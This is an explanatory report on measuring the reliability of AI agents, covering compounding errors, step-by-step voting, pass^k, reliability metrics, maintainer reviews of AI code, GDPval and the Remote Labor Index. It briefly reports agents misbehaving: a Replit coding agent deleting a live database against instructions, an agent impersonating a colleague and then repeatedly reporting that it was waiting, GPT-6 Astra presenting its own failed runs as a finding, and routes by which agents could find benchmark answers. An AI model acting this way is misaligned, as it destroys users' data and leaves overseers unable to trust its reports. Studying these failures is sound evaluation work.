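An agent's earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues found this in their adding task when they gave models one word at a time and had them answer without first writing out their reasoning. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but by the 15th its chance of having made no mistakes was below 50%. They counted a step as correct if the model added correctly to its own previous total, so an inherited error didn't count as a new one, but accuracy on individual steps still fell.

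To find the cause, the researchers edited the earlier answers that the models could see. When every earlier answer was correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at step 100. The models made more mistakes as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of errors will most likely continue with another error.

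Larger models were just as vulnerable. However, Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were not vulnerable, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Most leading agents now use models of this kind, so this cause of accelerating failure probably matters less than it did. Removing the earlier answers also helped models that didn't reason first.

Mittal also found that accuracy on individual steps fell, from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Some of this drop may come from a single mistake that makes later answers wrong, and some from formatting errors. In 21% of runs, the model at least once produced output that the scaffold could not parse as an action.

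Agents can also lose track of the goal or repeat themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The same study traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error entered a median of 18% of the way through the run and took a median of another 67% of the run to become visible. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in most of these no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, agents or tools detected a problem but never removed the error.

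An AI model annotated the runs, all of which were failures. The sample excludes runs in which an agent made a mistake, fixed it and finished the job, so the study can't show how often agents recover.

### Recovery from mistakes

Repairing mistakes can help an agent complete longer tasks as much as avoiding them can. Suppose the agent moving the shop's billing code errs in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten mistakes, perhaps because a failed test reveals the problem. Unrepaired mistakes then occur in 0.1% of steps, so the agent can take 693 steps instead of 69 at a 50% success rate.

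People may be better at repairing their mistakes than agents were in 2025. Ord noted that the people in METR's data succeeded on about half of tasks lasting 1.5 hours. If their failure rate had been constant over time, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. They may have been repairing their mistakes, though mixing skilled and less skilled people would also make success fall more slowly as tasks get longer, as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

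### Splitting the task and voting on each step

If errors are hard to repair late in a run, a system can instead catch each one before the next step depends on it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had managed five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, before their success rate collapsed.

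MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, and made a separate request for every move. Each request contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned one move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated the request until one answer had appeared three more times than any other, then passed the position from that answer to the next step. It discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because they were more likely to be wrong.

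If each vote is correct with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the correct answer with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, the chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly with a single vote per step is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

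The lead in votes needed at each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step. But if each request covers several moves, the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of moves per request, because votes count together only when their entire sequences match. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting in their adding task, where each vote was for the final total of a long run.

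Voting works best when errors are independent. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong in two separate runs. During the full puzzle, however, a few moves were unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents MAKER as an example of how splitting a task and checking each part can keep errors low in very long tasks. Its theory does not extend to agents that debate one another, because an agent can be persuasive and wrong.

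The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, each step has only one correct move, and the position of the disks contains all the information needed for the next one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle, but their aim was to test whether a language model could follow instructions for a million steps.

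A shop could use the same approach to convert 10,000 old invoices to a new format, if the rules are fixed and correct conversions are easy to compare. It would be much harder to use the approach to find out why some customers are overpaying, because nobody knows the steps in advance and each one depends on what the agent has already learned. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents split up the task themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. Voting still can't correct a misunderstanding that every copy of the model shares. If the instructions leave out the shop's rule for rounding taxes, the agents may all produce the same wrong invoice.

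## Whether an agent succeeds every time it tries

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next or are the same every time. Suppose the online shop tests two customer-service agents on 100 kinds of request, such as refunds and changes of address, and each succeeds in 80% of its attempts. The first agent always succeeds on 80 kinds and always fails on the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of success on every request. If the shop sends each kind of request eight times, the first agent gets all eight right for 80 kinds, but the second does so for only about 17, because 0.8^8 is about 0.17.

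The shop can avoid the first agent's failures by sending those 20 kinds of request to its staff, but it can't predict when the second agent will fail.

### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers use two similarly named measures of success over repeated attempts. The first, pass@k ("pass at k"), is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and the second, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks and equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1.

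| Attempts (k) | First agent, pass@k and pass^k | Second agent, pass@k | Second agent, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 8 | 80% | almost 100% | 17% |

pass@k is the older measure. It comes from research on code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, in which an agent has to get the same request right for every customer. A programmer with good automatic tests should prefer the second agent, which nearly always produces something that works within four attempts. The shop should prefer the first.

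In τ-bench, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow the company's written rules. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A program checks whether the database ends up in the one correct state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The simulated customer words things differently each time, so the conversation varies between attempts at the same task. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass and still break a rule, for instance by issuing a return before the customer has confirmed it.

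If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, they estimate the two measures as

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For an agent that succeeds in six attempts out of eight, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

GPT-4o, one of the best models in 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If it had always solved the same tasks, pass^8 would also have been 61%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore dependable on some tasks and unpredictable on many others.

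Newer models do better, though not on everything. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* tested 18 models on routine tasks from seven areas of business, and GPT-5.5 came first with a pass^5 of 52%. Its average success rate could be anywhere from 52%, if it either always or never solves a given task, to 88%, if it is equally likely to fail at every task. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding that agents need more of both.

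### What a 50% time horizon means for one task

A 50% time horizon of two hours could mean that an agent always completes the same half of two-hour tasks and always fails the rest, or that it has an even chance on each task. METR says the answer is somewhere in between. GPT-5, for example, always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

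Suppose that GPT-5 has an even chance of succeeding on each attempt at a mixed task. Its single-attempt success rate across all tasks is then 50%. It would succeed on all eight of eight attempts for about 33% of tasks, and on at least one for about 67%. If it had an even chance on every task, its single-attempt rate would still be 50%, but the other two figures would be 0.4% and 99.6%.

The 50% figure is therefore a reasonable forecast for a first attempt at an unfamiliar task, but a poor one for a second. After one failure, the task is twice as likely to be one that GPT-5 never solves as one it sometimes solves, so a retry has only about a 17% chance of success. After two failures, the chance is 10%. For a two-hour job that takes five minutes to explain and ten to check, the break-even success rate is 12.5%, so one retry is just worth making but a second is not.

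Succeeding every time in METR's tests is also limited evidence of reliability, because METR usually runs each task only six times. An agent with a 61% chance of success on a task would pass all six runs about 5% of the time. The third of tasks that GPT-5 always solved may well include some that it would fail one time in ten.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or that the tasks are too hard for it. Rabanser and colleagues try to separate the two by measuring how an agent behaves as well as how often it succeeds. The final version of their study, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It uses twelve metrics to measure four dimensions of reliability, two to four for each.

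| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same types of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change, and when instructions are reworded, each divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, measured in three ways |
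| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They attempted only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. They repeated the tests with typos and abbreviations in the instructions, with simulated tool failures, and with dates and field names in a different format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

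For outcome consistency, they take the share p of attempts at a task that succeeded and calculate

(2p − 1)²

then average the result over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four out of five scores 0.36 and three out of five scores 0.04. Over many attempts, the first of the shop's agents would score 1 and the second 0.36. With only five attempts the score is somewhat generous, since an agent that flipped a coin each time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

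This formula corrects the one in the preprint, which gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, even if four out of five attempts had the same result. Four readers noticed the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the team publishes its scores.

For calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by the agent's stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

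calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group × |success rate − average confidence|)

Suppose an agent makes 100 billing repairs. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them and gets 75% of those right. It states 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 55% right. Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05), or 0.89.

Well-calibrated confidence scores aren't always useful. If the shop's second agent stated 80% confidence in every answer, its calibration would be perfect, but nobody could use the scores to tell its good answers from its bad ones. A second metric, discrimination, measures how often a successful task received a higher confidence score than a failed one, with 0.5 being no better than chance. The third, based on the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and it penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

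### What the Princeton team found

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The newer models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 fit the same pattern. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The data include no models released since May 2026.

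The update also closed three routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers, including a file in the agent's own working directory that contained the correct answer and copies of the benchmark on the web. These routes may have inflated earlier accuracy scores.

Agents were more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order they took them. The order can matter even when every attempt succeeds. If an agent sometimes charges a card before checking the stock and sometimes after, an interruption between the two steps will leave the customer charged in some attempts but not in others. Costs also varied a lot between attempts at the same task, especially on GAIA.

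Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but rewording the instructions made several less accurate on GAIA. Most leading models handled the rewording well on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline request allows only a few valid actions, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA research question can lead to an entirely different web search.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.2 a calibration score of 0.73 but a discrimination score of only 0.57, so its confidence is little help in identifying the tasks it got wrong.

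### Why safety is not in the overall score

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averaging can hide rare disasters. They mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to. Doing this once in a thousand tasks would barely lower an agent's average score.

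To score safety, an AI model reads the record of each task and looks for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

where a severity of 1 is the worst. GPT-5.2 broke a rule in about 5% of its τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.625, which gives it a safety score of 0.97. Including that in the average would have raised its overall reliability from 0.81 to 0.85, although about one customer in twenty had met with a violation.

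Recent models break fewer rules than older ones, and wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, points out that the severity scores are only as reliable as the AI model that assigns them. Rabanser and colleagues list this among their study's limitations and say in their essay that they are still working on how to measure safety.

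### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

The published scores imply that outcome consistency, the metric closest to pass^k, makes up only one ninth of the overall score, while the Brier metric makes up a third. The Brier metric accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the agents with the highest and lowest overall scores on the tracker.

The Brier metric partly depends on accuracy. An agent that is always 100% confident gets a score equal to its success rate, so an overconfident agent appears more reliable if it gets more answers right. Across the 15 agents, overall reliability and accuracy correlate at about 0.92.

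Comparing the two rates of improvement is also hard because the scales differ. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, which leaves plenty of room for growth. Robustness ranges from 0.84 to 0.99, and even the weakest agent scores 0.92, so this third of the overall score had little room to rise.

Some of the robustness tests may be too easy. Each tool call has a 20% chance of a simulated fault, but in Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the test software retries up to three times before it returns an error. At their stated recovery rate, only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

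The temperature settings may also hide some progress in consistency. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and the researchers set it to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so the researchers ran them with their defaults. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, and they may have looked less consistent than they would have under equal conditions.

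The outcome-consistency scores are more informative than the overall average. The three agents that are 79% or 80% accurate score between 0.81 and 0.87. They would score about 0.5 if their failures were as random as those of the shop's second agent, so the best agents on the tracker are more like the shop's first agent. But a score of 0.85 means that between 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed results in just five attempts. This is direct evidence that even good agents are inconsistent on a substantial minority of tasks, and it doesn't depend on how the twelve metrics are weighted.

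The evidence comes from only two benchmarks and includes just 26 airline tasks. The PREreview reviewer notes that neither benchmark covers fields such as healthcare or law, where failures are more serious. Rabanser and colleagues agree that their tasks represent a narrow range of real work. They used only one scaffold per benchmark and plan to test Claude Code and Codex.

Evidence from other tasks supports the general concern but not every detail. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, tested agents on software repair, data transformation and choosing the right software function. Their structural changes to the tasks included moving a bug's description into a simulated issue tracker and renaming variables throughout the code. Agents that coped with reworded instructions often failed after these changes. Rabanser and colleagues found nearly the opposite,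 probably because their structural changes were milder.

Rabanser and colleagues answer two broader objections. One is that agents will become reliable as models improve, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. They agree that this holds at perfect accuracy but argue that agents are far from it. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that.

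The other objection is that reliability may be improving quickly in absolute terms even if accuracy is improving faster. If the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They consider a straight line unrealistic because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Progress could still be rapid if each step took only a year or so, but their data aren't enough to determine how long a step takes.

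### Whether consistent failure should count as reliable

An agent can score high on outcome consistency by failing every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 17% of its tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the two most consistent agents solve only 35% and 20% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that this is because large models have more ways to attempt a task. Small models may also score well partly because they fail the hard tasks every time.

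Rabanser and colleagues separate consistency from accuracy and recommend reporting both. Their argument that consistent failures are easier to manage holds for the shop, which receives the same kinds of request every day. It is weaker for a programmer whose billing fault has never occurred before. The programmer can't know in advance whether the agent always fails on such faults, so a consistent failure is as surprising as a random one, and retrying won't fix it.

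*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the ordinary success rate, so consistent failure earns no credit. Suppose an agent always fails nine of ten jobs and succeeds half the time on the tenth. Its outcome consistency on Princeton's formula is 0.9 over many attempts, but its score on this ratio is only 0.25. The ratio should still be reported with the success rate, because an agent that always solves one job in a hundred and never solves the others gets a perfect score.

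## Finished work judged by people

A success rate depends on who or what decides whether the work is good enough. Most agent benchmarks use a program to grade work, which is quick and cheap but covers only what a program can check. An agent's repair to the shop's billing code might pass every automatic test and still be so badly organised that the shop's programmers refuse to use it. Several research groups have therefore asked people to judge finished work.

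### Code that passes the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two ways of judging on 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in METR's first developer trial. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, and 1.3 hours on average. METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold, without showing it the developers' tests. The agent passed those tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points.

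METR staff then read 15 of the agent's changes in full and judged that none could be merged into the project without more work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't work properly.

The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each of the 15 changes mergeable, and an average of 26 minutes for the four that had passed. The agent's unaided success rate was zero, but a developer could still have saved time. An average task took 78 minutes by hand, so using the agent would have been faster if writing the instructions and reading the result took less than 36 minutes. METR warns that the repair times are very rough, and the people who estimated them were not the projects' own developers. In the trial, developers using AI tools of the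 same generation were 19% slower, so the repair estimates may be too low, or instructing and checking the AI may have taken up the time saved.

In a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written code. The code was written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, in which an agent succeeds if its code passes the project's tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, covering 95 of the problems. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling the maintainers which were which.

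The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR treated this as the highest score anyone could expect and divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% scored 50%. Even after this correction, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores (35 points without it), and maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests.

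Some of the rejected changes broke other code or failed to fix the problem, while others worked but were badly written. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. Test scores alone would not have shown this, because the two models passed the tests on almost the same number of problems.

METR also converted both results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Neither figure is precise, because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified take people a similar amount of time, but the difference is large. It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, merge rates rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference largely disappeared when METR left out GPT-5, which was not the top scorer when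 it came out.

METR published no repair times for this study, but the maintainers rated how close each change was to being mergeable. Even when METR counted every change rated above 80% as a success, the scores were only about half of the test scores. Many of the changes therefore needed more than minor fixes.

### Strict reviewers and strict tests

The maintainers may have been too strict, since they rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. On average, they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of those rejections were about small matters of taste. Dividing the scores by 0.68 corrects for this if maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones and never accept bad changes. If they accepted some bad changes, the corrected scores are too high.

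The comparison was also unfair to the agents because each had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems, and does not regard the result as a limit on what agents can do. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, a fault in nearly all of the changes METR had reviewed in 2025.

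Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. METR showed maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found valid changes for only one of the problems. The sample was small and not random, and people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, so this error could be more common elsewhere. In this benchmark, though, the tests wrongly passed the AI's changes much more often than they wrongly failed them.

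Both METR studies used large, mature projects with high standards. A programmer writing a single-use script wouldn't care about most of the faults the reviewers found.

### GDPval

Most office work has no automatic tests, so OpenAI had people judge every result in its main analysis of GDPval. From the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, OpenAI chose 44 well-paid occupations in which people work mainly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to use field reports to write up an insurance claim investigation.

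Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by the AI and a human expert, and typically spent more than an hour on each comparison. They could sometimes guess which was which, because models have recognisable styles and Grok's output occasionally included its name. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time.

In OpenAI's first results, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. The experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, put the best score in February 2026 at 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. AI companies have released stronger models since then.

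Patwardhan and colleagues estimated costs as well as speedups for an expert who tries a model once, checks the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. An expert's time costs $361 per task without AI. Checking the model's work costs $86, and using GPT-5 costs less than a dollar.

| Success rate | Speedup | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o, wins only) | 0.87 | about $401 |
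| 39% (GPT-5, wins only) | 1.12 | about $306 |
| 60% (GPT-5.2 Pro, wins only) | about 1.5 | about $230 |
| 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, wins and ties) | about 1.8 | about $180 |

The last two rows show the same calculation for the later scores, on the assumption that GPT-5.2 Pro is as fast and cheap as GPT-5, which is probably generous, and that checking still takes 109 minutes. Raising the success rate from 39% to 74% then raises the time saved from about 11% to about 46%. An expert who kept trying GPT-5 until it produced something better than a human's work would spend about $220 per task.

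An output can lose to the human's version and still be usable. Only about 29% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing outputs were "bad" or "catastrophic". Another 23% put the model's work ahead of the human's after all, and most of the rest were acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of comparisons, so at most about 18% of all its outputs were unfit for use. Its success rate could therefore be reported as 39% or as more than 80%, depending on the standard.

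The tasks were also easier than office work in one respect, because the instructions contained everything the model needed to know. When OpenAI cut the instructions by more than half, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. Bad formatting was a smaller problem. Telling GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them, among other instructions, raised its win rate by about five points.

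### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. The projects include architectural plans, product designs, animated videos, games and data analysis. The freelancers took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the average price was $633. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files and had to produce everything the client had ordered.

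An agent succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a "reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues call the share of successes the automation rate. Manus, the best agent in October 2025, had a rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Nearly half of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. Failures included an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes and a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next.

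Mazeika and colleagues report that the three evaluators who judged each project agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the judgements were reliable, because almost every project failed, and evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. This mattered little at first because many of the failures were obvious, but Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work improves and its faults become harder to find.

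The best score has risen about sixfold in less than a year, from roughly six projects to 38. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Anthropic's Fable 5 a rate of 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Fable 5 still led the leaderboard in late July 2026, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. With 240 projects, chance could move Fable 5's score by four or five percentage points in either direction, far too little to explain the rise. An earlier figure of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to Fable 5 before testing was complete, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains.

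Some of the improvement came from a better test setup. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work until it was good enough or the money ran out. But a better setup was not enough by itself, since Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the software and time limits. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of setup, though its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

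A model with a low automation rate can still save a useful amount of time. Evaluators took 11 minutes on average to judge a project. If a freelancer could brief Fable 5 in five minutes, check its work in 11 and do the project by hand when it failed, the average working time would fall by about 15%. The saving with GPT-5 on GDPval was smaller, even though its success rate was more than twice as high, because checking took a much larger share of the time. But a freelancer would have to check the work without the finished human version that the evaluators had for comparison. Using Fable 5 could also lose money, because a 15.8% chance of avoiding a $633 fee is worth about $100, which is less than Fable 5 costs if it uses its whole budget.

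The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human ratings of older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%. It also gave Opus 4.8 more than twice the score that people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, unfinished 3D model. To notice the flaws, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, and current agents are often bad at using such programs. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so researchers could use it to track progress, but employers couldn't rely on it to estimate how much of the work is usable.

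### Why the results are so far apart

GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons on GDPval but completed 1.7% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Differences in the standard of success can't explain this gap, because both benchmarks compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the Remote Labor Index counts ties as successes, while the 39% excludes them. Many of GPT-5's losing outputs on GDPval were still acceptable, so a standard of "acceptable as delivered" would have widened the gap.

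Task length doesn't fully explain how well models do. They did better on GDPval tasks, which take people about seven hours, than on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which take about four times as long. But the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects within the index got longer. Agents can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and law tasks that take about two hours. The best score was 30% in February 2026, far below the 74% on GDPval, though APEX-Agents' designers had deliberately made the tasks hard and surrounded the useful files with irrelevant ones.

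The type of work probably matters most. GDPval tasks are mainly research and writing, and they usually produce documents, slides or spreadsheets. Most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index call for something to look at or listen to. The first agents' few successes on the index included reports, data collection and interactive charts, as well as logos and sound effects. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check and correct their own work, especially on buildings, games and websites, where checking requires looking around or trying things out.

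Brand and Burnham point out that agents also had to use weaker tools, because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers used in the tests. A freelance project may require several files that match one another, and a client could reject the whole delivery because one is corrupt.

### Which tasks to include

Both benchmarks leave out a lot of work, so neither score is the share of office or remote work that AI can do. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that evaluators can't inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, which agents are relatively good at. It also excludes teamwork and talking to clients, which may be harder for agents, so its score could be too low or too high. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication with other people. About 5% of its public tasks require an analysis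 of a period that was in the future when the experts wrote them, so newer models may be able to look up what happened.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing tasks by their share of GDP. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven across the economy, and that a test of the best models should cover the fields where those models will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but GDPval's approach is better for measuring how much ordinary office work AI can do.

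An employer could avoid the problem by testing AI on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Epoch AI ran in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. But Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

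Some of the faults would be easy to overlook. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which a manager who read only the conclusions might have believed.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models in November, and again none met the standard. But Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, models will continue to fail most of the test no matter how much of Epoch's work they take over.

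## Records of AI agents at work in companies

Benchmarks and graded projects test agents on work prepared for the purpose. Companies whose staff use agents every day have records of real work, including what people asked for, when they were typing and what happened to the code. Researchers have used these records to estimate both time saved and unaided success. These studies don't require anyone to give up AI, whereas METR's second developer trial suffered because so many developers refused to work without it. But they also don't randomly assign anyone to work without AI, so researchers need another way to estimate what would have happened without it.

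### Estimating time saved from transcripts

A transcript shows how a person worked with an agent, but not how long the same work would have taken without it. METR (2026) had an AI model estimate the missing time. The material was 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, which seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and each day, METR calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

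To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, METR first used GPT-4o to shorten each transcript by summarising what the agent did, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then read the shortened version, judged which requests had succeeded, and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same results. METR instructed it to allow no time for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that an agent had introduced and an experienced engineer would have avoided.

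METR measured the time with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Writing to three agents in the same window counted as ten minutes in total. Suppose the online shop's programmer types messages in nine windows during a morning, which counts as 1.5 hours, and the judge estimates that the results would have taken six hours by hand. The factor is 6 ÷ 1.5, or 4, which is a saving of 75%.

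The factors for METR's staff ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. METR calls them a soft upper bound on the true gain, partly because the judge's time estimates seem too high. METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 estimates by staff, most of them about their own transcripts. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's and ranked the tasks well (a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale), but most were longer. The staff's figures were also guesses, so agreement between the two doesn't prove that either is right.

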